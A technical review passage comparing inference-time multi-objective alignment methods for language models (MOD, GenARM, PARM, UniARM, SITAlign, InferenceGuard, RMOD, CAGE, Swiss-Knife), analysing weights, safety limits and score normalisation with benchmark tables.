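The best-known result for MOD combines three copies of Llama-2-7B, each tuned for one of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, MOD's average reward was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for Rewarded Soups, a gain of 12.8%. The percentage overstates the difference, because these scores have no natural zero and the helpfulness score alone ranged from −0.83 to 1.91 across the three tuned models.

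MOD scored higher than Rewarded Soups on harmlessness (0.50 against 0.22) and humour (0.67 against 0.46), but lower on helpfulness (0.15 against 0.49). MOD had the higher weighted reward in seven of ten weightings of all three goals. Rewarded Soups had the higher reward in the other three, including both cases where helpfulness had more than half the weight.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues used MOD to mix a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general answer quality. Parameter averaging cannot combine models of different sizes, but MOD only needs them to share a vocabulary.

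| Weights (coding, safety, quality) | Toxic replies on Toxigen | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 5% | 41.68 | 33 |
| Safety model alone | 0% | 26.2 | 45.5 |
| Quality model alone | 1.1% | 27.4 | 49.5 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.01% | 21.95 | 48.5 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.58% | 45.12 | 44 |

The safety model alone produced no toxic replies on this test, so the near-zero toxicity can't be credited to mixing itself. The result in the last row is more impressive because it combines low toxicity with a better coding score than any single model's. The equal mixture was worse at coding than all three of its component models, so a mixture can also lose an ability that every model has to some degree.

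Retraining for each weighting still did better in some tests. It gave better trade-offs than MOD between harmlessness and humour, and a different retraining method was slightly ahead on helpfulness and safety with Alpaca-7B. On Reddit summaries, MOD generally did better than retraining.

### One token-level reward model per goal

MOD requires tuning a full copy of the language model for each goal, which takes a lot of compute when the model is very large. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) keeps the large model unchanged and instead trains reward models that can be much smaller.

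Their reward model has the form of a language model. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability π_r, and the reward for a reply is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Training uses ordinary comparisons of complete replies and adjusts the model until preferred replies have higher totals than rejected ones. The decoder then multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by those of each reward model:

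new probability ∝ base probability × π_helpful^(w₁/β) × π_harmless^(w₂/β).

This form does not restrict which preferences the reward model can represent. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be turned into a log-probability by subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt. The subtraction shifts the reward of every reply to the prompt equally, so it changes neither their ranking nor the ideal distribution.

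The form also makes scores for unfinished text less arbitrary. The probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to one, so each token's probability has to reflect all the ways the reply could continue. The scores are still approximate, because the reward model does not weight those continuations by how likely the base model is to write them.

The extra factor for the base model can change the outcome. If the helpful and harmless distributions in the earlier example came from reward models, equal weights and a β of 1 would give "Sure" a probability of 0.54 and "Sorry" 0.34, because the base model's higher probability for "Sure" now counts too. "Sorry" would be most likely only with a β below about 0.47.

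On HH-RLHF, where a single reward covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's reply in 65% of comparisons with ARGS and ARGS's reply in 26%. Against a model fine-tuned on the same preference data, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. With separate rewards for the two goals and Alpaca-7B as the base model, GenARM gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups and about the same as retraining for each weighting. In that test, Xu and colleagues let the harmlessness coefficient go up to 5 but the helpfulness coefficient only up to 1, which suggests that equal weights do not necessarily give the two goals equal influence.

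### One reward model for every weighting

GenARM trains its reward models separately, so they don't learn to work together, and it has to run all of them for every token. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with one reward model that takes the preference weights as an input.

PARM builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a large parameter matrix θ₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which contain far fewer numbers. PARM puts a small square matrix W between them:

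θ(w) = θ₀ + s × B × W(w) × A,

where w is the list of preference weights and s is a fixed scale. This is the "bilinear" adapter. Half of W is the same for all users and is meant to capture what the goals have in common. The other half depends on the preference weights through a single linear layer.

In the main experiments, that adjustable half is a four-by-four block, so the system recomputes only 16 numbers for each adapted matrix when a user changes the weights. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, as in a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the 65,536 numbers in B and A stay the same.

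The benefit of the bilinear form is that a single B and A can serve many choices of preference weights. Lin and colleagues describe the form as more expressive than LoRA, but for any one choice of weights, B × W is another thin matrix, so ordinary LoRA could represent the same change.

Each training step draws preference weights at random and updates the reward model to reduce the weighted sum of its errors on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Like DeAL's joint reward model, it learns from both goals together, but it is trained on many trade-offs between them instead of one.

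### Good trade-offs and obedient ones

Hypervolume measures how good a method's range of trade-offs is, but not whether each result matches the weights that produced it. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the mean inner product. For each setting, they multiply every score by its preference weight and add the products, then average these sums over all settings.

Suppose a method scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and 1 and 3 when the weights are reversed. The mean inner product of the scores and weights is then 2.6. If the method swapped these results between the two settings, the mean would fall to 1.4, although the hypervolume would stay the same. But a high mean inner product does not prove that a method follows the user's weights, because the measure also rises with the scores themselves. A method that ignored the weights and always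 scored 3 on both goals would get 3.0.

The table shows results for helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, with 11 weightings of the two objectives. In the 65-billion-parameter test, the steering models have 7 billion parameters. Rewarded Soups has no result there because it would require tuning the large model, and MOD's result is for a variant in which small tuned models guide the large one.

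| | Alpaca-7B, hypervolume | Alpaca-7B, mean inner product | Alpaca-65B, hypervolume | Alpaca-65B, mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | – | – |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 121.73 | 3.46 |

PARM scores best on both measures. GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD with both base models, but MOD has the higher mean inner product. GenARM reached some good trade-offs, but Lin and colleagues found that its results clustered together and left gaps, so a user who asked for a particular balance was less likely to get it. GenARM's larger hypervolume may matter more to a developer who will test many settings and keep one, while the mean inner product is more relevant for a system that lets each user choose.

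PARM's hypervolume lead over GenARM fell from 14% with the smaller base model to 6% with the larger one, but its mean inner product was still nearly twice GenARM's.

Training one reward model on all the weightings seems to account for much of PARM's better match with users' weights, and its new adapter for most of the gain in hypervolume. Lin and colleagues also trained a version with a simpler adapter, in which the preference weights affect only the diagonal entries of the small matrix. Its hypervolume was 101.81, hardly more than GenARM's, but its mean inner product was 1.62, about double GenARM's. The comparison with GenARM is not perfectly controlled, since PARM was trained for two passes through the data and each GenARM reward model for one.

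PARM's largest lead came with three goals: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A reward model with 1.1 billion parameters guided Llama-2-7B-Chat. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12, compared with 44.38 for GenARM, and its mean inner product was 1.42, compared with 0.93.

A high weight on harmlessness does not rule out a harmful reply. When a user asked for a good way to embarrass someone publicly, PARM with a harmlessness weight of 0.7 warned against it but then made suggestions, such as telling a joke at the person's expense. With a weight, enough helpfulness can still outweigh the harm, whereas a limit would exclude any reply above a set level of harm, however helpful it was.

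### Adjusting shared features

*UniARM*, from February 2026, keeps PARM's single reward model but changes how the preference weights enter it. PARM's adapter has one part for features that the goals share and another for features specific to the user's mix of goals. *UniARM* attributes some of PARM's errors to these features interfering with each other. Its own adapter computes only shared features, h′, and then scales and shifts them:

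new features = (1 + γ) × h′ + η.

The lists γ and η depend on the preference weights and have one number for each feature. If a shared feature has the value 2, a γ of 0.5 and an η of −1 give (1 + 0.5) × 2 − 1 = 2. When γ and η are zero, the features don't change, which keeps training stable at the start.

To compute γ and η, the reward model uses short written descriptions of the goals. It turns each description into a vector and averages the vectors according to the preference weights. The reward model learns which of two replies is more helpful and which is more harmless and, through an additional training term, which is better overall for the sampled weights.

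*UniARM* repeated the Alpaca tests with replies limited to 512 tokens, half the earlier maximum, so its PARM figures differ slightly from those above.

| | Alpaca-7B, hypervolume | Alpaca-7B, mean inner product | Alpaca-65B, hypervolume | Alpaca-65B, mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| UniARM without the overall comparison | 123.53 | 3.23 | – | – |
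| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 | 131.81 | 3.76 |

With Alpaca-7B, hypervolume rose by 18.5% and the mean inner product by 30.2%, without additional trainable parameters. The gains with Alpaca-65B were 9.1% and 6.8%. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the gains were 5.4% and 10.7%.

The overall comparisons use labels from the same reward models that score the final replies, which could favour UniARM. The middle row suggests that this is not the main reason for its lead, because most of the gain over PARM remains without those labels. The shared features matter more than these labels. When the adapter could only scale and shift the base features, without learning shared ones, its hypervolume was 99.52 and its mean inner product 2.20, both below PARM's. These tests support the new design, but they compare only the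 scores of finished replies, so they do not establish that interference between features caused PARM's lower scores.

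## Should safety be a weight, a limit or a worst case?

Some methods use preference weights to balance safety against other goals. Others set a limit on harm or protect whichever goal a reply serves worst.

### How helpfulness can pay for harm

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the decoder has two candidate replies. The first gives full instructions and scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. The second declines the dangerous part, answers the rest, and scores 5 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness. With equal weights, the first wins by 6 to 5.5. If the harmlessness weight is raised to 0.6, the second wins by 5.6 to 5.4. But if the instructions were more detailed and scored 10 for helpfulness, the first would win again, by 5.8 to 5.6.

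If a decoder weights harmlessness by w and helpfulness by 1 − w, it accepts a one-point loss in harmlessness for any gain in helpfulness above w/(1 − w) points. This threshold is 1.5 points at a harmlessness weight of 0.6 and 9 points at 0.9. Reward models usually have no maximum score, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh the loss at any weight below 1.

A very high safety weight also distorts the choice between safe replies. Suppose one answer to a cooking question scores 9 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness, while a nearly empty answer scores 1 and 9. At a harmlessness weight of 0.9, the nearly empty answer has the higher weighted score, 8.2 to 8.1.

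### A minimum score for harmlessness

Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, argue that some goals are requirements to meet, not quantities to keep raising. They take the idea from Herbert Simon's work on satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Their method, SITAlign, maximises one objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. With helpfulness as the main objective, it looks for next-token probabilities π that maximise

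average Q₁ under π − β × KL(π ‖ base model),

provided that the average Q₂ under π is at least the threshold. Q₁ and Q₂ are a candidate token's values for helpfulness and harmlessness. The solution is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp((Q₁ + λ × Q₂) / β).

The number λ is the weight on safety. It is zero if the average safety score already meets the threshold, and otherwise just large enough to raise the average to the threshold. The limit therefore becomes a weight that the decoder recalculates for every token.

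In the three-token example, the chance of a safe ending was 0.30 after "Sure", 0.98 after "Sorry" and 0.70 after "It", or 0.53 on average. Suppose the three are equally helpful and β is 1. A threshold of 0.5 on the average changes nothing. A threshold of 0.7 requires a λ of about 1.8, which lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.34 and raises that of "Sorry" from 0.25 to 0.48. Because the limit applies to the average over tokens, the decoder still picks "Sure" about a third of the time, whereas value-filtered decoding with the same threshold would reject it.

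Finding the exact λ would take an iterative search at every token, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation that can be solved directly. It estimates Q₁ and Q₂ by having an already tuned model finish the reply after each of ten candidate tokens and scoring the results. Errors in either step can leave a reply below its threshold. The paper's theorems bound the loss on a measure that combines the main objective with the thresholds, so they do not bound how far harmlessness alone can fall short.

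Chehade and colleagues chose the threshold from a small experiment. They scored Zephyr-7B's replies with a reward model, on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 rated over 90% of replies scoring at least −12 as harmless, so they used that score as the threshold. By the same test, up to one in ten replies that meet the threshold may be harmful.

GPT-4 then compared each method's replies with the base model's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, but MOD did better on harmlessness. The two methods made different trade-offs, and MOD might have matched SITAlign with more weight on helpfulness. SITAlign's harmlessness threshold was also lenient. It corresponded to a 50% rate of wins and ties, so GPT-4 judged the base model's reply less harmful in the other half of the comparisons. Raising the threshold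 improved harmlessness only up to a point, and made replies less helpful.

### A safety budget that runs down

InferenceGuard, from Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, applies its limit to each reply instead of an average. Every reply starts with a safety budget, and a learned cost model charges it for harmful text as the reply grows. Suppose the budget is 10 and three successive passages cost 3, 4 and 5. The remaining budget is then 7, 3 and −2. Once it reaches zero or less, the candidate receives a penalty large enough to rank it below any candidate still within budget, however helpful it is. (The full method also discounts later costs slightly.)

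An unfinished reply can have budget left and still be likely to run out before it ends. InferenceGuard therefore trains a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the base model's internal state and the remaining budget as input. One part estimates the probability that the budget will last until the end of the reply, and the other predicts how helpful the finished reply will be. The critic was trained on five replies from the base model to each training prompt.

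The decoder searches over blocks of text, sampling 128 blocks of 32 tokens each in the main experiments. It penalises those with an estimated probability of 0.5 or less of staying within budget, ranks the rest by predicted helpfulness, and extends the best quarter. For example, if three blocks have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and predicted helpfulness of 5, 7 and 9, the second ranks first and the third, which is penalised, ranks last.

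If every block fails, the decoder samples again and bans each token that a failed candidate used at the same position. After two rounds, it continues with the candidates it has, even if none passed.

### What "almost surely" covers

Ji and colleagues prove that their approach is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The proof assigns an infinite penalty to any reply that exhausts its budget. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a reply would make the average penalty infinite. So if the best policy has a finite average penalty, it never exhausts the budget.

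The theorem is correct, but it assumes the hardest part. It does not prove that the search finds the best policy, or that a policy with finite cost exists for every prompt. In the search, a block passes if an imperfect critic rates it more likely than not to end safely, and blocks that fail can still be accepted after the second round.

The theorem also defines safety by the cost model's scores, so harm that the cost model fails to detect doesn't count against the budget. The derivation assumes that costs are never negative, yet most of the average costs in the experiments are below zero. If the decoder adds negative costs to the total, a harmless opening could build up extra budget for a harmful passage later.

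In practice, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of replies within the safety limit on Alpaca-7B, compared with 29.47% for the base model. On Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training, the rate rose from 75.89% to 100%. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so a separate judge might not find every reply safe, even on Beaver-7B-v3.

These tests did not include jailbreaks. Ji and colleagues leave those for later work and say they still need to analyse whether the guarantee would hold.

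### Pricing harm or budgeting it

The same experiments compare the budget with a fixed penalty for harm. Ji and colleagues modified several older methods to subtract the safety cost, usually multiplied by five, from the helpfulness reward. They also tested some of these methods with the budget rule instead. Beam search, which keeps several partial replies and extends the best ones, allows a close comparison because InferenceGuard builds on it.

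| | Alpaca-7B, within budget | Alpaca-7B, helpfulness reward | Beaver-7B-v3, within budget | Beaver-7B-v3, helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200, price | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| ARGS, price | 75.8% | 3.21 | 81% | 2.26 |
| Beam search, price | 50.19% | 6.58 | 87.35% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
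| InferenceGuard | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

Giving safety a weight can produce a good average without keeping individual replies within the limit. On Alpaca, beam search with a safety weight had an average safety cost of −1.02, almost the same as InferenceGuard's −1.01, but only half of the beam search replies stayed within the limit. A weight keeps rewarding extra safety in replies that are already safe, and those gains can offset bad failures in other replies when the costs are averaged.

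A better-chosen safety weight might have performed better in this comparison. Ji and colleagues tried a second value only for best-of-500 on Alpaca, where doubling the weight raised the share of replies within the safety limit from 52.17% to 54.01% and lowered the reward from 6.04 to 5.51.

The budget also explains only part of InferenceGuard's lead on Alpaca. Replacing the safety weight with a budget in beam search added about nine percentage points. InferenceGuard reached 88.14% without its critic, and the critic added three points, so most of the remaining gain probably came from resampling with different tokens after a failure. Doubling the number of candidates in beam search with a budget added only three points.

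A reply can stay within budget and still be poor. When the cost model alone guided ARGS, 98.4% of Beaver's replies stayed within budget, but the average reward was 0.01 and the published examples are barely grammatical. InferenceGuard avoids this by ranking acceptable candidates by helpfulness. Its search is slow, taking 71 seconds per reply on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver, compared with about one second for either base model.

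### Protecting the worst-served goal

A developer may not know the right weights or the right limit. Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), from Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, needs neither. It treats decoding as a game in which one player chooses the model's probabilities π to maximise

λ × (w₁ × helpfulness value + w₂ × harmlessness value) − KL(π ‖ base model),

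and an opponent chooses the weights to make the result as low as possible. The opponent puts weight on the goal with the lowest expected score. When neither player can do better, every goal that still has weight has the same expected score, and any goal doing better than that has a weight of zero. A large λ concentrates the weight on the worst-served goal, while a small λ keeps the weights nearly equal.

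The practical version samples 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each and uses a trained value function to rate each block on each goal. A short iterative calculation finds the weights, and the decoder keeps the block with the highest weighted value. It then recalculates the weights for the next block.

Suppose there are two equally likely blocks. The first has a value of 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the second has a value of 2 for both. Equal weights would favor the first block. Harmlessness is the worse-served goal, so RMOD gives it all the weight and picks the second. On another prompt, the first block might have a value of 1 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and the second 2 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. Helpfulness is now the worse-served goal, so RMOD picks the second block, giving up two points of harmlessness for one of helpfulness.

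The rule therefore gives safety no special protection. With equal weights, the model's reply to a question about the ugliest part of its body scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. With RMOD, the scores were 1.41 and 1.15. That is an improvement for a harmless question, but a refusal of a dangerous request can also score low on helpfulness, and the rule would then also push the model towards a more helpful reply.

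Which goal counts as worst served also depends on how the scores are scaled. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score doesn't change the choice under a weighted sum, but it can make helpfulness the lowest score and shift all the weight to it. Son and colleagues normalised the rewards in their five-goal test to reduce this problem.

On HH-RLHF prompts with a small Gemma 2 model, the reward for the worse-served goal was 1.27 with RMOD and 1.12 with equal weights. The gain was smaller when GPT-4o judged the replies. A reply won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower of the base model's two. RMOD won 59.1% of the time and equal weights 57.6%, a difference of about 15 prompts out of 1,024. Picking the most helpful of 16 complete replies, without considering harmlessness, won 58.5% of the time.

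The case for RMOD is stronger when there are more goals. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, Son and colleagues tested five goals: safety, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Equal weights made safety worse while improving the other four, whereas RMOD improved safety. When they removed the safety goal, RMOD had higher average rewards than equal weights on all four remaining goals, so protecting the worst-served goal does not always hurt the others. In a separate test with up to ten human values, such as autonomy and compassion, both methods did worse as the number of values grew, but RMOD still did better than equal weights.

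Recalculating the weights added less than 4.5% to the time per token. Both RMOD and the equal-weight version still took about ten times as long as the base model, because they generate and score 16 candidates for each block.

### Treating objectives as parties in a game

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different game. In economics, common agency means that several parties offer payments to one agent to influence what it does. In the paper's method, CAGE, each objective is a party and the language model is the agent.

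For every candidate token, each objective offers an incentive between zero and its preference weight times its reward for that token. The decoder adds up the offers and computes

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(total incentive / τ),

where τ controls how closely the model stays to its original probabilities. Suppose τ is 0.1, helpfulness offers 0.1 for "Sure", and harmlessness offers 0.2 for "Sorry". The probabilities of "Sure", "Sorry" and "It" change from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.45, 0.51 and 0.04.

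Each objective's payoff is its expected weighted reward minus the expected incentive it offers, so offering more than necessary lowers the payoff. At every decoding step, a solver finds the best offers for each objective over the 50 most probable tokens while holding the other objectives' offers fixed, and repeats this until the offers stop changing.

The game shares the problem with weighted sums, because helpfulness can still offset harm. Chen and colleagues prove that the final probabilities maximise a weighted sum of the rewards minus two penalties. The first is the usual KL divergence, and the second grows as any token's probability falls further below its original level. With two objectives and a τ of 0.1, cutting one token to a tenth of its original probability adds a penalty equal to 0.46 points of weighted reward. The second penalty helps keep replies varied, but it also makes harmful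 tokens harder to suppress.

CAGE nevertheless did well on the usual measures of trade-offs. With Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, its hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was 261.26, compared with 114.05 for MOD, 110.66 for GenARM and 102.64 for PARM. That is 129% above the best baseline, although the paper's text gives the improvement as more than 200%. CAGE's mean inner product was 0.795, compared with 0.513 for MOD. With Alpaca-65B, CAGE's hypervolume was 36% above GenARM's.

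The comparison with GenARM is the most informative, because CAGE uses the same reward models and changes only how they are combined. But PARM finished last here, although it clearly beat both MOD and GenARM in its developers' tests, so the way Chen and colleagues reproduced the baselines may account for some of the gap.

CAGE's advantage nearly disappeared with three goals. For helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its hypervolume was 7.26 and GenARM's was 7.17. CAGE did better when the weights covered helpfulness and one other goal, but worse when they covered only harmlessness and humour. It also took 67 seconds per prompt, while GenARM took 22, because of the calculation at each token.

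### Choosing a rule

The three rules can each select a different reply to the same request. Suppose the opening example had a third reply, which scored 7 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. Equal weights would still select the full instructions, with 6 points against 5.5 for each of the others. A minimum harmlessness score of 4 would select the new reply, which is the more helpful of the two that meet the minimum. The worst-case rule would select the reply that scored 5 and 6, because its lower score of 5 is higher than the lower score of either other reply.

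The right choice depends on what a harmlessness score of 4 means in practice. Developers can use weights without knowing this, and users can adjust them freely. Weights suit goals such as humour and brevity, where trading a little of one for more of the other does no damage. They are less suitable for preventing serious harm, since no setting excludes it.

A limit matches the way people usually think about serious harm, and it lets the decoder optimise for helpfulness among acceptable replies. But it is only as good as the threshold and the model that measures harm. A limit on total harm also treats many small harms like one large one. If the limit is 10, a single passage with a harm score of 9 is acceptable, while 101 tokens that score 0.1 each are not. Adding up harm this way can favour short replies, and Ji and colleagues found that ARGS often gave very short answers to stay within the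 limit.

A developer who sets a limit also has to decide what happens when no candidate meets it. InferenceGuard continues with failed candidates. Returning a fixed refusal would enforce the limit more strictly but would cause more refusals when the critic is wrong.

The worst-case rule is most useful when every goal is essential and nobody can say how much each should count. But it can give up a lot on one goal for a small gain on another. If one reply scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and another scores 3.5 for both, the rule picks the second, losing 5.5 points of helpfulness to gain half a point of harmlessness.

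SITAlign, RMOD and CAGE all multiply or rank by weighted scores, and differ mainly in how those weights respond to the text so far. Only InferenceGuard ranks every candidate that exceeds the safety limit below all acceptable ones, however helpful it is. For serious harm, that rule is better if the cost model is reliable. Preference weights can still be used to choose among the replies that pass.

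## Do the preference weights do what the user asks?

A user who gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight expects the two goals to matter equally. With most of the methods so far, whether they do depends on how large each scoring model's scores are.

### Scores without a common scale

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of replies, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one reply to the other. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), but that does not affect the choice of reply under a weighted sum.

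The spread of the scores causes more trouble. In theory, a score difference of 2.2 between two replies means that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 90% of the time. That measures how much people agree, not how much the difference matters to them, and training choices can also stretch or shrink the scores. If one model's scores vary ten times as much as another's, the sum of the two depends mostly on the first.

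Suppose a decoder has three candidate replies and gives harmlessness and honesty a weight of 0.5 each.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.16 |
| Honesty | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.216 |
| Weighted sum | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.75 | |
| Normalised harmlessness | 0.93 | 0.46 | −1.39 | 1 |
| Normalised honesty | −1.39 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, normalised | −0.23 | 0.69 | −0.46 | |

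The first weighted sum selects reply A, as harmlessness alone would, even though A is by far the least honest reply. Honesty would need more than two-thirds of the weight to change the choice. In general, a goal's influence is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. Here, harmlessness has 91% of the influence.

Normalising the scores within the batch of candidates fixes this. For each goal, the decoder subtracts the average score of the three replies and divides by their standard deviation, so both goals have the same spread. Equal weights then select reply B, which is nearly as harmless as A and the most honest of the three.

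*ParetoSlider* (2026) derives the same rule, weight times spread, for training image models. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a plain sum can fail badly. They trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, more variable one for readability. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. Its translations beat the untrained model's in 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% when Ichihara and colleagues normalised each reward separately.

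Chen and colleagues cap the incentives in CAGE, but this does not solve the problem, because an objective with larger raw rewards also gets a higher cap.

### What normalising can distort

Normalising within a batch discards the size of the original differences. Harmlessness scores of 5.01, 5.00 and 4.99 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, as would scores of 9, 5 and 1. Harmlessness therefore keeps its full influence even when the candidates barely differ in safety. If every candidate is dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets a high normalised score.

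A fixed reference would keep small differences small. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses one during training, mainly because batch statistics shift as the model learns. But the choice may not always matter much. In another training experiment, *Which Preferences to Train On?* found similar trade-offs whether it rescaled rewards by their known range or scored each sample against its batch.

Equal spreads do not guarantee equal influence either, because goals can overlap. Suppose harmlessness and honesty always rank the candidates identically, and helpfulness is unrelated to both. With equal weights and normalised scores, harmlessness and honesty effectively act as one goal with twice the weight of helpfulness. A formula from Ichihara and colleagues then gives each of them a correlation of 0.89 with the total, compared with 0.45 for helpfulness.

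Wang and colleagues propose a different transformation, which estimates the probability that a reply beats a reference reply on each goal and adds the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both goals, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Adding logarithms ranks the replies by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.81 for the first and about 0.45 for the second, so the new rule prefers the reply that does well on both goals. This makes it harder for a high score on one goal to make up for a low score on another, but it does not equalise the goals' influence.

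### How Swiss-Knife picks the next step

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, September 2026) applies batch normalisation at decoding time. It uses two frozen models from the Qwen2.5 family. A 3-billion-parameter drafter proposes seven candidates for the next step of the reply. A 7-billion-parameter backbone carries three LoRA adapters, tuned for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

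Each adapter scores each candidate by how much more probable it makes the text. The score is the average over the candidate's tokens of

0.1 × (log-probability with the adapter − log-probability without it).

The decoder normalises each adapter's scores across the seven candidates and adds them up, weighted by the user's preferences. It then runs a five-round tournament that, as in chess, pairs candidates with similar ratings. Each comparison produces a probability of winning, and the ratings rise or fall accordingly. Half of the comparison depends on the weighted scores and half on the text's probability under the drafter. If the adapters' next-token predictions are uncertain, the winning probability moves toward 50%.

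Finally, the decoder draws one candidate at random, favouring those with high ratings and high weighted scores, adds it to the reply and starts again. With the published settings, the draw favours these candidates only weakly. Suppose the seven candidates are evenly spaced, equally uncertain, and ranked the same way by the tournament and the adapters. The best candidate then has about a 23% chance of being chosen and the worst about 8%, compared with 14% each if all had equal chances.

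### Near-ties and scoring errors

The case for comparing candidates and sampling among them, instead of taking the highest score, rests partly on a stability theorem. Karmakar and colleagues prove that with pairwise comparison and soft selection, errors in the scores shift the selection probabilities by at most a fixed multiple of the largest error. A decoder that always takes the maximum has no such guarantee. If two candidates score 0.501 and 0.500, errors of 0.0006 in opposite directions can reverse their order, and the decoder then switches completely from one to the other.

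This argument for pairwise comparison is weaker than it looks, because sampling directly from the scores, without a tournament, also changes gradually as the scores change. Switching between near-tied candidates does little damage either, since if every score is within 0.001 of its true value, the highest-scoring candidate is at most 0.002 worse than the best one. The theorem also applies only to the normalised scores that enter the comparison. If all seven candidates nearly tie, normalisation widens the gaps between them and can turn a tiny error in the original scores into a large one.

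Some evidence favours the softer comparison. Karmakar and colleagues tested it on 125 harmlessness prompts against a tournament in which the higher score always wins. The softer comparison lowered average judged toxicity from 0.089 to 0.047 and reduced the number of highly toxic replies from nine (7.2%) to four (3.2%). They report no figures for sampling directly from the adapter scores, so the tournament itself may not be necessary.

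The uncertainty estimates seem to work mainly by softening every comparison. Randomly reassigning them among the candidates did not hurt results, but setting them all to zero made results slightly worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, found that softening protects only modestly against overestimated scores.

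### What happened without normalisation

Karmakar and colleagues tested normalisation on 60 prompts at seven weight settings. Harmlessness scores typically varied about six times as much as honesty scores. With equal weights and no normalisation, the predicted influence was therefore 52.2% for harmlessness, 39.0% for helpfulness and 8.9% for honesty.

The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the replies' quality, safety and honesty scores, so it falls sharply if any one of them is low. Removing normalisation lowered the balanced score by 0.217. Honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196, while safety rose by 0.009, which was not statistically significant. This order matches the predicted shares of influence, in which honesty lost the most.

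However, the test removed every normalisation step at once, including those that balance the tournament against the adapters in the final draw. Those steps gave the two about equal influence, and without them the tournament term was typically 524 times as large as the adapter term. The raw adapter scores differ by only thousandths, so the drafter's probabilities may have decided most of the tournament as well. Some of the loss could therefore come from choosing the drafter's most probable text rather than from an imbalance between the three goals. Safety was also unlikely to change much, since even the unsteered backbone scored 0.975 in the main comparison.

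### Six methods on the same prompts

The main comparison tested each method on 120 prompts, 40 each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, at seven weight settings. This gave 840 judged replies per method, except for best-of-N and Rewarded Soups, which have 839 because one judgement failed for each. The last column gives the share of paired replies on which Swiss-Knife had the higher balanced score.

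| | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score | Swiss-Knife higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | – |
| Unsteered backbone | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 62.7% |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 65.8% |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 67.2% |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 72.1% |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 88.6% |

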